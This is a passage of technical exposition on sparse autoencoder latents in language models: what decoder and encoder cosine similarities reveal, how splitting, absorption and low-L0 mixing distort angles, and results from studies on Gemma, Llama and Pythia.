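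Their method uses all the directions together. Let $W$ be the matrix whose columns are the feature directions. The eigenvectors of $F = WW^{\top}$ are the directions in activation space that $F$ only stretches. In the example, $F$ stretches everything in the hand-game plane by 1.5 and the coin axis by 2, so the eigenvalues sort the five features into the right two groups without labels. Ivanov and colleagues prove that each feature falls into a single group of this kind when the features use all the capacity. Across 3,200 toy networks, capacity use was close to that limit. They have not shown the same for a language model.

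Even where the method works, it shows which features share dimensions but not why. Toy networks trained on independent features also produce opposite pairs and triangles. In the weights, an opposite pair that exists only because the network compressed independent features looks exactly like a pair with opposite meanings, such as "heads" and "tails". Determining whether the interference is incidental or structural requires knowing when the features are active or how the model uses them.

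### Splitting

The SAE itself also creates small angles between latents. The simplest case is splitting, in which several latents in a larger dictionary together cover the inputs that one latent covers in a smaller dictionary. In an idealised version that Suvorikova and colleagues describe, the small dictionary has a parent latent with decoder direction $d$ and activation $z$. The large dictionary replaces it with children that all have direction $d$, and each child takes over the activation $z$ on its own share of the inputs. Exactly one child contributes $zd$ at every token, so the reconstruction does not change.

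The decoder cosine between any two children is 1, but their activation similarity is 0 because they never fire together. A child's activation similarity with the parent is the square root of its share of the parent's squared activation, so it is 0.5 for each of four equal children. In this model, a small angle is an excellent sign of relatedness, since the children are parts of one feature, but one could not detect this relationship from how often they fire together.

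In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied latents that respond to the first letter of a word. In one Gemma Scope dictionary, they found two latents for words beginning with L, one for the lowercase letter and one for the capital. To detect such splits, they trained a classifier on one latent and then on two, and counted the pair as a split if the second latent raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by more than 0.03. Splits were more frequent in SAEs with a lower L0. The decoder directions of the two L latents presumably share a component for the letter and differ in one for the case, which would make their cosine high but less than 1.

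*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) suggests that latents do not simply become finer as dictionaries grow, contrary to what many researchers assume. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on two models that turn texts into vectors. About 70% of the latents in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had a match in every larger dictionary. They also followed three hierarchies of concepts, covering word prefixes, places and species. The SAEs recovered every level best at one of the two largest sizes, and some parent concepts that had faded at intermediate sizes came back.

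Peng and colleagues' explanation is that a growing dictionary learns the model's features roughly from most to least common, provided that its L0 is suitable, and eventually becomes large enough to represent both parents and children. If that is right, some of the small angles that splitting causes occur only in dictionaries of intermediate size. Once the parent has its own latent again, the children's latents no longer need to include its direction, so the angles between them should widen. Peng and colleagues tested whether latents persist but did not measure those angles. They also worked on vectors for whole texts, so the result may not apply to the activations inside a language model.

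### Absorption

Absorption can occur when one feature implies another. The token "short" starts with S, so an accurate dictionary would fire both a "short" latent and a "starts with S" latent on it. An SAE can instead add the "starts with S" direction to the decoder direction of the "short" latent and leave the general latent off for that token. This gives the same reconstruction with one fewer active latent, which lowers the sparsity penalty.

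*A is for Absorption* demonstrates this in a toy model with four orthogonal features in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. The researchers then made the second feature occur only with the first, keeping the second feature's frequency the same. The first latent kept the correct decoder direction but stopped firing whenever the second feature was present. The second latent's decoder direction became a sum of both features. The other two features, which remained independent, were unaffected.

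The resulting cosine follows from a short calculation in the model of Suvorikova and colleagues. Let the general feature have direction $d_{\mathrm{gen}}$ and the specific feature direction $d_{\mathrm{sp}}$, both of length 1 and at right angles. Suppose that whenever the specific feature is present with strength $h$, the general one is present with strength $ch$. Their joint contribution to the activation vector is

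$$h\,d_{\mathrm{sp}} + ch\,d_{\mathrm{gen}} = h\,(d_{\mathrm{sp}} + c\,d_{\mathrm{gen}}).$$

The vector in brackets has length $\sqrt{1+c^2}$, so a single latent can provide the whole contribution if its decoder direction is

$$d_{\mathrm{abs}} = \frac{d_{\mathrm{sp}} + c\,d_{\mathrm{gen}}}{\sqrt{1+c^2}}$$

and its activation is $\sqrt{1+c^2}\,h$. Its cosine with the general latent is

$$d_{\mathrm{abs}} \cdot d_{\mathrm{gen}} = \frac{c}{\sqrt{1+c^2}}.$$

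If the SAE's penalty is proportional to the sum of the activations, the absorbing latent incurs a smaller penalty than two separate latents. At $c = 1$, the sum is about $1.41h$ with the absorbing latent and $2h$ with separate latents.

The same algebra applies to sibling latents. If the latents for "short" and "small" both absorb "starts with S" at the same strength $c$, and their own directions are at right angles, their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of $c^2/(1+c^2)$.

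| Strength $c$ of the general feature relative to the specific one | Cosine of absorbing and general latents | Cosine of two absorbing siblings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 (63°) | 0.20 (78°) |
| 1 | 0.71 (45°) | 0.50 (60°) |
| 2 | 0.89 (27°) | 0.80 (37°) |

All of these angles would be 90 degrees in a dictionary that gave each feature its own latent, so the cosine is misleading about the model's geometry. It is still sound evidence that the latents are related, because one feature implies the other. The decoder cosine is a better guide to this relation than co-activation, because the general and the absorbing latent never fire together and so have an activation similarity of 0.

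In practice the overlap can be too small to notice. In a Gemma Scope dictionary of about 16,000 latents, *A is for Absorption* examines a latent that responds to most words beginning with S but not to "short", which activates a dedicated latent instead. The researchers trained a linear probe, a type of classifier, to find the "starts with S" direction in the activations, and compared both latents with it. The "short" latent's decoder direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. But on that word the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly as the main latent usually did, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Ablating the "short" latent strongly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter. When the researchers first removed the probe direction from the latent, ablation no longer had a significant effect.

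If the two latents overlap only along the probe direction, their decoder cosine is about 0.12 × 0.6, or 0.07. Among 16,384 random directions in Gemma's space, an average direction's nearest neighbour would have a higher cosine than that. The researchers' later test for absorption requires a cosine with the probe of only 0.025, little more than one standard deviation for random directions, so the main evidence is the large ablation effect that the test also requires. With this test they found absorption in every SAE they examined, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Absorption can produce cosines anywhere from the chance level to nearly 1, depending on how strong the absorbed feature is relative to the rest of the latent's output.

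### Mixing at low L0

Splitting and absorption both start from a real connection between two features, whereas mixing can arise between features that merely tend to occur together. It happens when an SAE has too few latents, or can activate too few at once, to give every feature in the input its own latent. The latents that do fire can then reduce the reconstruction error by including a small part of the directions of features that often occur with their own.

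Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, isolated the effect by training an SAE with only one latent on two orthogonal features. If the features were independent, the latent learned the first one correctly, and the shared offset $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$ absorbed the average of the second. The latent took on a positive component of the second feature if that feature occurred only with the first, and a negative component if it was less likely when the first was present.

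The signs follow from ordinary regression. Suppose the latent's activation is 1 when the first feature is present and 0 otherwise, and the second feature also has strength 1. The squared error is smallest when the offset contains the second feature in proportion to its probability without the first, and the latent adds

$$P(\text{second} \mid \text{first}) - P(\text{second} \mid \text{not first}).$$

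For the probabilities in the experiments, this difference is 0 when the features are independent, 0.2 when the second feature requires the first, and −0.1 when the two are negatively correlated. When the second feature required the first, the component in the trained SAE was slightly larger than predicted, about a quarter of the main one, presumably because the encoder direction also picked up some of the second feature and made the latent fire more strongly when both were present.

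A low L0 has the same effect even if the dictionary has enough latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a toy model with five orthogonal features, two of them active on average, in which one central feature was correlated with each of the other four. With an L0 of 2, the SAE learned all five correctly. They then started another SAE from the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the other four features each acquired a positive component of the central feature, but no components of each other's features. When they reversed the correlations, the components became negative, and without correlations the latents did not mix features.

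Their worked example shows that an SAE can reconstruct its inputs better when the angles between its latents are wrong. One feature occurs alone on 40% of inputs and together with a second on another 40%, each with strength 1, and the SAE can use only one latent per input. With the correct directions, it misses the second feature whenever both occur, and the expected squared error is 0.4. If the first latent instead points along 0.6 times the first feature plus 0.4 times the second, the error drops to about 0.15. That latent now has a cosine of 0.55 with the latent for the second feature, although the features are at right angles. In the 50-feature toy model described earlier, an SAE with an L0 of 5 instead of the correct 11 had an error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary restricted to the same L0 had an error of 4.88.

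Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that the correct dictionary is not even a local optimum when L0 is too low. The proof covers SAEs without a shared offset, where the gain always comes from adding a positive component of a co-occurring feature. The evidence for negative components is experimental, and the regression argument above suggests that the offset makes them worthwhile.

Mixing also brings together latents that are not directly correlated. Suppose latents $i$ and $j$ stand for orthogonal features and each includes some of a third feature, with coefficients $\gamma_i$ and $\gamma_j$ when the decoder directions have length 1. If the third feature is orthogonal to both, their decoder cosine is

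$$d_i \cdot d_j = \gamma_i \gamma_j.$$

With coefficients of 0.3, two of the outer latents in the five-feature model would have a cosine of 0.09, although only the central feature connects them. Two negative coefficients also raise the cosine, because their product is positive. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a latent for French poetry might contain a negative component of "Harry Potter", because the two rarely occur together. A latent for tax law might contain one for the same reason, which would slightly raise its cosine with the French poetry latent.

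A single product of this kind is small, but the contributions of different third features add up. If two latents shared 100 orthogonal components, each with a coefficient of 0.05 and matching signs, their cosine would be 0.25. For so many signs to match, the two features would have to occur alongside many of the same other features across the corpus. That is a kind of relatedness, though a looser one than the cosine might suggest.

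How common this is in public SAEs depends on the correct L0, which nobody knows for a real model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it at 200 to 250 for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and find that most public SAEs have an L0 below 100. They base the estimate partly on the average cosine similarity between decoder directions. In some layers this average varies little over a wide range of L0, so they recommend using it mainly to rule out values that are clearly wrong. The estimate agrees with a separate test, in which SAEs in that range were also best at predicting labelled concepts from a few latents.

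### Telling the causes apart from the weights

Someone who has only an SAE's weights can compute the cosine between two latents but cannot tell what caused it, and researchers have interpreted it in incompatible ways. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* treats decoder cosine as a direct measure of semantic redundancy. *Tree SAE* (2026) treats a high average cosine between latents and their nearest neighbours as a sign of composition, meaning that several latents represent the same information. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso take a high average over all pairs to suggest that L0 was badly chosen. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* supports its redundancy reading by arguing that encoder directions measure shared meaning poorly, partly because training turns them away from the mean activation. That is a reason to prefer decoder directions, but it does not show that close decoder directions must share a meaning.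 The redundancy reading fits splitting, but an absorbing latent and its general latent are related without being redundant, and two latents that share only a mixed-in component may be neither related nor redundant.

Encoder directions can help distinguish absorption from mixing. According to *Feature Hedging*, absorption gives the general latent's encoder direction a negative component of the specific feature, which keeps the latent from firing when that feature is present, but leaves its decoder direction unchanged. Mixing affects both directions alike. When the single latent in the toy experiment mixed in a second feature, that feature's component was about equally large in both directions. So if two latents have similar decoder directions, and one's encoder direction has a negative component of the other's specific feature, absorption may be the cause.

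This works in toy models with a few orthogonal features, where nothing else disturbs the pattern. In real SAEs, encoder and decoder directions differ for almost all latents. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) reports an average cosine of about 0.8 between a latent's encoder and decoder directions in the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, falling to about 0.55 in early layers, and much lower values in a comparable collection for Llama 3.1 8B. The difference is too widespread for absorption to be the only cause, and *A is for Absorption* warns that there may be others. Splitting is probably one of them, since child latents with similar decoder directions need encoder directions that keep them from firing on each other's inputs.

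Activations add useful information to the cosine. *C$^{2}$R* (2026) introduces a training penalty against splitting and absorption. It selects pairs of latents by their squared decoder cosine, then scales the correction by how strongly they fire. The earlier OrtSAE penalises close decoder directions regardless of activation, which risks destroying rare latents that are legitimately close to others.

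Retraining is even more informative, because widening the dictionary increases absorption but reduces mixing from a shortage of latents. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso used this effect of width to measure mixing in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. They added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training, and checked whether the old decoder directions moved more along the new ones than along random directions. As a control, they gave a copy of the SAE the same extra training without new latents. The movement was largest in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but was still present at 65,536. By the same logic, an angle that stays constant across widths and values of L0 is more likely to come from the model.

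In some cases, no amount of retraining the SAE would show whether a small angle between latents comes from absorption or from the model's own geometry. For example, a model could have a general feature along $g$ and a specific feature along $s$, at right angles and always equally strong when both are present. Ignoring everything else, its activation vectors are multiples of $g$ on most general tokens and multiples of $g + s$ on the specific ones. A second model could produce exactly the same activation vectors with two features that never occur together, one along $g$ and the other along $g + s$. An SAE trained on either model receives the same data and can learn the same two decoder directions, with a cosine of 0.71. That cosine is a result of absorption in the first case but accurately reflects the angle between the model's features in the second.

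If the strengths of the two features in the first model varied independently, the vectors for specific tokens would spread out over a plane, and the data would favour two separate directions. Peng and colleagues assume such variation when they prove that a model's features are unique. Without it, the two models differ only in what their later layers do with the vectors. The first model's later layers also use $g$ on the specific tokens. An experimenter can detect this by removing the $g$ component there and measuring the effect on the output, as the experiment on "short" did for the first letter.

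## Why encoder and decoder directions disagree

In trained SAEs, a latent's encoder and decoder directions usually differ by tens of degrees, so the encoder cosine and decoder cosine for a pair of latents can differ in size and even in sign. The directions differ because they serve different purposes. The decoder direction has to be the right vector to add to the reconstruction, while the encoder direction has to measure how much of that vector is present when other latents contribute to the same activation vector. Nanda (2023), in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, calls them the "representation" direction and the "detection" direction. One would expect them to coincide only if all the representation directions were at right angles to each other, which superposition rules out.

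### Detecting one latent beside another

Suppose two latents have decoder directions $d_1$ and $d_2$ of length 1 with cosine $\rho$. Both are active, with strengths $h_1$ and $h_2$, and nothing else is present, so the activation vector is $x = h_1 d_1 + h_2 d_2$. If the SAE used $d_1$ as the encoder direction too, it would read

$$d_1 \cdot x = h_1 + \rho\, h_2,$$

which is wrong by $\rho h_2$. To recover $h_1$ exactly, the encoder direction $w_1$ must satisfy $w_1 \cdot d_1 = 1$ and $w_1 \cdot d_2 = 0$. In the plane of the two decoder directions, only one vector does:

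$$w_1 = \frac{d_1 - \rho\, d_2}{1 - \rho^2}.$$

The numerator is $d_1$ minus its component along $d_2$, and the denominator restores the correct strength. Swapping the indices gives $w_2$.

The numerator has squared length $1 - 2\rho^2 + \rho^2 = 1 - \rho^2$, so $w_1$ has length $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. Since $w_1 \cdot d_1 = 1$, the self-cosine is

$$\cos(w_1, d_1) = \sqrt{1-\rho^2}.$$

The inner product of the two numerators is $\rho - \rho - \rho + \rho^3 = -\rho(1-\rho^2)$. Dividing by the product of their lengths, which is $1-\rho^2$, gives the encoder cosine:

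$$\cos(w_1, w_2) = -\rho.$$

The closer the two decoder directions are, the further apart the exact encoder directions must be.

For $\rho = 0.6$, the decoder directions can be $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, which are 53 degrees apart. The exact encoder directions are then $w_1 = (1, -0.75)$ and $w_2 = (0, 1.25)$, which are 127 degrees apart. Each encoder direction is 37 degrees from its own decoder direction, a self-cosine of 0.8. If the latents are active at strengths 5 and 2, the activation vector is (6.2, 1.6). Its dot products with the encoder directions are 5 and 2, the correct strengths, while its dot products with the decoder directions are 6.2 and 5. If only the first latent were active, at strength 5, the dot product with $d_2$ would be 3 even though the second latent is absent, whereas the dot product with $w_2$ would be 0.

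Separating the two latents exactly also makes their readings more sensitive to everything else in the activation vector. Each encoder direction has length 1.25, so a part of the vector that neither latent accounts for can change a reading by up to 1.25 times that part's length. This factor rises to 3.6 at a decoder cosine of 0.96.

The derivation also explains how absorption appears in the encoder. If an absorbing latent combines a specific and a general feature of equal strength, its decoder direction has a cosine of 0.71 with that of the general latent. The formula then gives the general latent the encoder direction $d_{\mathrm{gen}} - d_{\mathrm{sp}}$. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso found this negative component of the specific feature in their toy models.

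### One encoder for many sets of active latents

Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, give the general version. Let $S$ be the set of active latents and $D_S$ the matrix whose columns are their decoder directions. If no column is a combination of the others, the exact linear encoders for that set are the columns of

$$W_S = D_S\,(D_S^{\top} D_S)^{-1}.$$

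This matrix depends on $S$, but an SAE has only one encoder direction per latent and must use it on every token, whichever other latents are active.

Adding a third latent with decoder direction (0.6, −0.8) to the example gives the first latent two conflicting encoder directions. The exact direction is (1, −0.75) when it fires with the second latent, but (1, 0.75) when it fires with the third. If the two combinations are equally common and equally strong, the best compromise that still reads the first latent at full strength is (1, 0), which is its decoder direction. This compromise picks up 0.6 of either neighbour's activation. A latent that fires with different neighbours at different times can therefore have an encoder direction closer to its decoder direction than if it fired with only one of them.

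If the second latent accounts for 80% of the combinations, minimising the average squared error gives (1, −0.45) instead. The first latent then picks up 0.24 of the second latent's activation and 0.96 of the third's. This reduces the error on common combinations but increases it on rare ones, so an encoder direction depends on how often latents fire together as well as on the decoder directions.

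In a Gemma 2 2B dictionary of 16,384 latents, an encoder direction unaffected by the other latents would need a zero dot product with all 16,383 of their decoder directions. It has only 2,304 components, so it can meet these conditions only approximately. The small errors matter less when few latents are active at once.

### How much interference an overlap causes

The decoder cosine measures how much two latents' contributions overlap when both are present, but not how often that happens. To combine the two, Costa and Tolooshams define the effective interference between latents $i$ and $j$ as

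$$I_{ij} = \rho_{ij}\,\pi_{ij}\,M_{ij}.$$

Here $\rho_{ij}$ is the decoder cosine, $\pi_{ij}$ is the share of tokens on which both latents fire, and $M_{ij}$ is the average product of their activations on those tokens. In the toy corpus, the river and lake latents have a decoder cosine of 0.96 and fire together on one word in four, where the product of their activations averages 6.25. Their effective interference is 0.96 × 0.25 × 6.25 = 1.5.

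This number is part of the average squared length of the reconstruction, excluding the shared offset. The two latents' contributions have average squared lengths of about 7.8 each. Their overlap adds twice the effective interference, bringing the total to about 18.6, so the overlap makes up 16% of the total.

Effective interference is called constructive when it is positive and destructive when it is negative. These terms have a narrower sense here than in the work of Prieto and colleagues, where constructive interference helped the network reconstruct its input. Here, constructive interference only makes the reconstruction longer, which may increase or reduce the error.

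Dividing effective interference by the square root of the product of the two latents' mean squared activations gives the decoder cosine times the activation similarity. For rivers and lakes this is 0.96 × 0.2, or 0.19. The causal similarity in the toy model has the same value because the model's output scores are the coordinates of the activation vector.

In the idealised case of splitting, effective interference is 0 even though the children's decoder cosine is 1. Because effective interference is a product, very different pairs can also have the same value. Two latents that fire together on 10% of tokens with an activation product of 1 have the same effective interference as a pair with the same decoder cosine that fires together on 0.1% of tokens with an activation product of 100. For this reason, Costa and Tolooshams also examine the factors separately.

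### Four ways to accommodate overlap

To find out how an encoder deals with interference, Costa and Tolooshams combine two equations. When latent $i$ fires, its activation is $h_i = w_i \cdot x + b_i$, where $x$ is the activation vector after subtracting the shared offset. That vector is also the sum of all active latents' contributions and an error $r$. Substituting the sum for $x$ gives the encoder-consistency identity:

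$$0 = (w_i \cdot d_i - 1)\,h_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot d_j)\,h_j + b_i + w_i \cdot r.$$

The first term is the self-response mismatch, the amount by which the encoder overestimates or underestimates the latent's own contribution. The sum is the incoming cross-talk from other active latents. Each $w_i \cdot d_j$ is a cross-gain, the amount by which one unit of latent $j$ raises the reading of latent $i$. Unlike a decoder cosine, the cross-gain can change when the two latents are swapped, so $w_i \cdot d_j$ can differ from $w_j \cdot d_i$. The third term is the bias $b_i$. The last term is residual coupling, which is what the encoder picks up from the part of the activation vector that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

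For example, the river latent's encoder direction has an inner product of 5.4 with its own decoder direction and 4.4 with the lake latent's.

| Word | Self-response mismatch | Incoming cross-talk | Bias | Residual coupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danube | 22 | 0 | −22 | 0 |
| Athabasca | 11 | 11 | −22 | 0 |

The exact linear encoders for this pair would have a cosine of −0.96, but the actual encoders have a cosine of 0.32 because they also use a bias. The bias can cancel the other terms since the two activations add up to 5 whenever either latent fires. An encoder that relies on its bias works only for the combinations of activations that the data usually contain. On a word with both latents at strength 5, the river latent's encoder would output 27 instead of 5.

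The identity holds for any active latent, as long as the SAE doesn't rescale the readings of active latents. It becomes a prediction only with further assumptions. Costa and Tolooshams assume that the activations are nearly the best possible for the chosen latents, which puts the error at right angles to every active decoder direction. They then start with a tied SAE, which has no bias and uses the same unit vectors for its encoder and decoder, and relax one restriction at a time.

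In the tied SAE, the mismatch, bias and residual coupling are all zero, so the cross-talk must be zero as well. With two active latents, that requires orthogonal directions. With more, positive and negative overlaps can cancel on a particular token, but if the activations vary freely enough, all the directions that fire together must become orthogonal. For two active latents, Costa and Tolooshams show that a small training step of size $\eta$ changes the cosine by approximately

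$$-2\eta\,\rho\,\lVert h_i d_i - h_j d_j \rVert^2.$$

For $\rho = 0.6$, activations of 5 and 2, and a step of 0.001, the cosine falls from 0.60 to 0.58. A negative cosine rises towards zero in the same way. Tokens on which only one latent fires do not directly push the pair's cosine towards zero.

A learned bias can cancel the average cross-talk in a tied SAE. In the example with $\rho = 0.6$, suppose the second latent has an average strength of 2 when the first one fires. A bias of −1.2 on the first latent then corrects its reading when the second latent has strength 2, but the reading is 1.2 too low when the second latent is absent and 1.2 too high when the second latent has strength 4.

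Another option is to keep the shared direction and change the encoder's length, or gain. With average activations of 5 and 2, a gain of 5/6.2, or about 0.81, lowers the average reading from 6.2 to 5. Like the bias, the gain corrects the reading on average but not on every token.

An untied SAE can learn separate encoder directions and so approach the exact solution, with self-responses near 1 and cross-gains near 0. For the same two latents, the four options lead to different cosines:

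| What the SAE adjusts | Decoder cosine | Encoder cosine | Self-cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared direction | towards 0 | towards 0 | 1 |
| Bias | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Encoder gain | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Separate encoder direction | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.8 |

A practical SAE can use several of these at once. The cosine similarity between two latents' encoder directions therefore reflects the SAE's design as well as any relation between the latents.

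### Latents that fire together in Pythia-160M

Costa and Tolooshams tested these predictions in September 2026 on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a small open language model with 768-dimensional activation vectors. They trained four types of SAE with 16,384 latents, about 40 of them active per token. For each type they compared five versions: tied, tied with a bias, tied with a gain, tied with both, and untied without a bias. They trained each SAE on 200 million tokens and took their measurements on another 2 million.

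In the tied SAEs, pairs of latents that were often and strongly active together had decoder cosines near zero or slightly negative. However, the total squared overlap between directions rose during training, while squared effective interference fell from an early peak. Training had mostly separated the directions of latents that fired together, and had left or increased the overlap between other directions.

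Adding a bias, a gain or a separate encoder allowed some of the pairs with the most joint activity to have positive decoder cosines. The learned biases and gains were close to the predicted ones. The average discrepancy in the bias was 0.04 to 0.05 in SAEs that select the largest activations on each token or in a batch of tokens, and 0.11 to 0.14 in the other two types, where the assumption about the error held less well.

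The untied SAEs had the largest constructive interference in all four types. Their most jointly active pairs tended to have positive decoder cosines, but their cross-gains were close to zero. The decoder directions overlapped, but each latent's encoder responded little to the other's decoder direction, as the two-latent derivation predicts. Positive and negative interference together amounted to about 40–50% of the reconstruction's average squared length, and the net contribution was about 15–25%.

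These results make decoder cosines harder to compare between SAE designs. Two latents that often fire together may have a high cosine in an untied SAE and a cosine near zero in a tied one trained on the same activations, so a low cosine in a tied SAE is poor evidence that the latents are unrelated. In an untied SAE, a high cosine is compatible with two latents often firing together, but some of the overlap between their directions may come from mixing, which also gives co-occurring latents positive cosines.

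The same pattern appeared in separately trained, untied public SAEs for Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, and in SAEs for images of handwritten digits, so it is probably not specific to one training procedure. The evidence for the mechanism is weaker. The theory of the training step covers only two active latents, most comparisons used a single random start, and near-zero cross-gains across many pairs do not show that the encoders are exact for any particular set of latents.

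Individual directions also varied greatly between random starts, even though the overall patterns were stable. The decoder cosine between a latent and its closest match in another run averaged 0.71 in one type of SAE and only 0.43 in another. The average behavior of pairs of latents that are active together is therefore weak evidence about the angle of any one pair.

### Measured self-cosines

A latent's self-cosine is the cosine similarity between its encoder and decoder directions. It is 1 for every latent in a tied SAE. In untied SAEs it is usually well above zero but clearly below 1.

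| Source and date | SAEs | Self-cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Nanda, October 2023 | 16,384 latents on 2,048 neurons of a one-layer model | Median 0.5 (60°), excluding very rare latents |
| *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, 2026 | Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 9B | Mean about 0.8 (37°), falling to about 0.55 (57°) in early layers |
| *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, 2026 | Llama Scope, Llama 3.1 8B | Well below the Gemma values at all depths |
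| Zhang and Wang, October 2026 | Several collections for small models | Medians from 0.64 to 0.91 (50° to 24°) |

Nanda's distribution also had two slight peaks, around 0.5 and 0.75, which he could not explain. A bug let the lengths of his decoder directions drift during training. The cosine does not depend on length, but the drift may have affected which directions the SAE learned. The Llama Scope dictionaries in the comparison had 32,768 latents and the Gemma Scope ones had 16,384, so the lower values for Llama may be due to the SAEs, the language model or both.

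The exact encoder for a latent points along the part of its decoder direction that is at right angles to all the other active decoder directions. If a share $R^2$ of the decoder direction's squared length lies in the space spanned by the others, the cosine between the latent's encoder and decoder directions (its self-cosine) is $\sqrt{1-R^2}$. A self-cosine of 0.8 requires a share of 36%, which can come from a single neighbour with a decoder cosine of 0.6 or from many smaller overlaps. A self-cosine of 0.5 requires a share of 75%.

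Random overlap between latents would produce only a small angle between a latent's encoder and decoder directions. In Pythia's 768 dimensions, 39 other random directions span a space that contains about 5% of a latent's squared length on average. The exact encoder would then have a self-cosine of 0.97, an angle of 13 degrees. Larger angles suggest that the latents active together overlap more than random directions do, or that the encoder direction is also shifted away from latents that are absent but easily confused with the one it detects. Splitting and absorption both create such latents. These causes can't be told apart from self-cosine alone.

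### Input tokens and output tokens

Researchers can also compare the encoder and decoder directions with the language model's weights. The embedding matrix turns each input token into a vector before the first layer, and the unembedding matrix turns the final activation vector into a score for every next token. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* multiplies each latent's encoder direction by the embedding matrix and its decoder direction by the unembedding matrix. The encoder projection ranks the input tokens that would tend to activate the latent. The decoder projection corresponds to the logit weights that Bricken and colleagues used.

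A latent's encoder and decoder word lists can differ because its input and output can be related in the model's computation without meaning the same thing. For example, Nanda found a latent that fired on phrases such as "and I" and raised the score of "'ll". For other latents, one list may be enough to suggest a topic. The decoder projection of a latent at layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B consists of words such as "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled".

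The study counts a list as coherent if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and the scores of its top hundred are concentrated on a few tokens. Averaged over all layers of Gemma 2 9B, about 25% of latents passed on the encoder side and 26% on the decoder side. These percentages depend heavily on the chosen thresholds, but the pattern across layers was more stable. Both pass rates were high in the early layers, lower in the middle and high again near the end.

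In Llama 3.1 8B, encoder projections were often coherent in the early layers but almost never after the first third of the model. Decoder projections were almost never coherent at the start, but more than half were coherent in the final layer. Llama has separate matrices for embedding and unembedding, while Gemma uses one matrix for both, which helps explain why Gemma's encoder and decoder curves are alike.

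For Llama, this suggests that encoder directions reveal more about token meaning in early layers and decoder directions reveal more in late ones. Two early latents that activate on related words could have similar encoder directions but quite different decoder directions for later layers to use. The study does not test whether the angles between latents follow this pattern. It also compares directions only with single tokens, so a latent for a grammatical construction or a topic may be meaningful even if its token lists are incoherent in both projections.

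The evidence for the two projections also differs. In 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model, ablating a latent with a coherent decoder projection changed the score of its top output token more than ablating a comparison latent did. The comparison latent fired on the same token and had a decoder direction of similar length. Ablation removes a latent's output, so it cannot show whether the encoder projection correctly identifies what activates the latent. Testing that would require running the predicted tokens through the model and recording whether the latent fires.

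Besides computing token scores, the study multiplies decoder directions by the weights of the next attention layer, which determine how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. It found latents whose ablation changed these attention patterns far more than ablating comparison latents did. Many of the latents it found had no coherent list of output tokens. A decoder direction can therefore have a specific function that its token scores do not show.

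### The case for decoder over encoder cosine

In October 2026, Zhang and Wang gave the most explicit argument for measuring redundancy with decoder cosine rather than encoder cosine. They reason that a latent's encoder direction mainly determines when it fires, while its decoder direction is the content it writes, so two latents that write the same vector duplicate each other's content even if they fire on different inputs. In support, they argue that sparsity makes encoder directions an unreliable guide to meaning and that training already removes latents with duplicate encoders.

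Their argument about meaning starts from the fact that activation vectors cluster around a mean direction. They argue that if an encoder direction were within about 40 degrees of that mean, the latent would fire on nearly every input. Sparsity therefore forces encoder directions to be almost at right angles to the mean, and the median angles in their SAEs are between 88 and 93 degrees.

This is weak evidence that sparsity determines the rest of the encoder direction. In a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, a random direction is also nearly perpendicular to the mean, and avoiding one direction leaves all the others available. The decoder directions in the same SAEs have median angles of 90 to 94 degrees, so this property does not distinguish encoders from decoders. The restriction is also less strict than suggested, because a negative bias can keep a latent off. In the toy corpus,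 the river latent's encoder direction is only 36 degrees from the mean, but the latent fires on just two of the four words.

Encoder cosines carry some information about decoder similarity, because latents with similar decoder directions tend to have more similar encoders than other pairs do. Among pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.7, Zhang and Wang report an average encoder cosine of 0.43 for the latents that account for most of the activation and 0.66 for the rest. Over all pairs, the averages were 0.06 for the first group and between 0.11 and 0.14 for the others.

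The positive encoder cosines are also far from the negative values that exact separation would require. This may be partly because many close pairs seldom fire together, so their encoders do not need to separate the two activations. Biases and compromises between different sets of active latents may also contribute. The two-latent derivation explains why encoders should turn away from overlapping decoders, but it does not predict the encoder cosine of a typical close pair.

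Zhang and Wang's second argument is that two latents with the same encoder direction can be merged. They say both latents fire on the same inputs with the same strength, so the SAE could replace them with one latent whose decoder direction is $d_i + d_j$. This would leave the reconstruction unchanged and reduce the sparsity penalty, so training should remove duplicate encoders. Training puts no comparable pressure on duplicate decoders, so they can persist.

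Merging works only if the thresholds match as well. Suppose two latents' encoders both produce a value $s$ before the bias is added, and the biases are −1 and −3. At $s = 2$, only the first latent fires, and the SAE adds $d_1$. At $s = 5$, the activations are 4 and 2, and the SAE adds $4d_1 + 2d_2$. Unless $d_1$ and $d_2$ are parallel, the direction of the sum changes with $s$, so no single latent can replace the pair, because a single latent always adds the same direction. Latents whose encoders have different lengths can be merged, but only if their biases differ in the same proportion.

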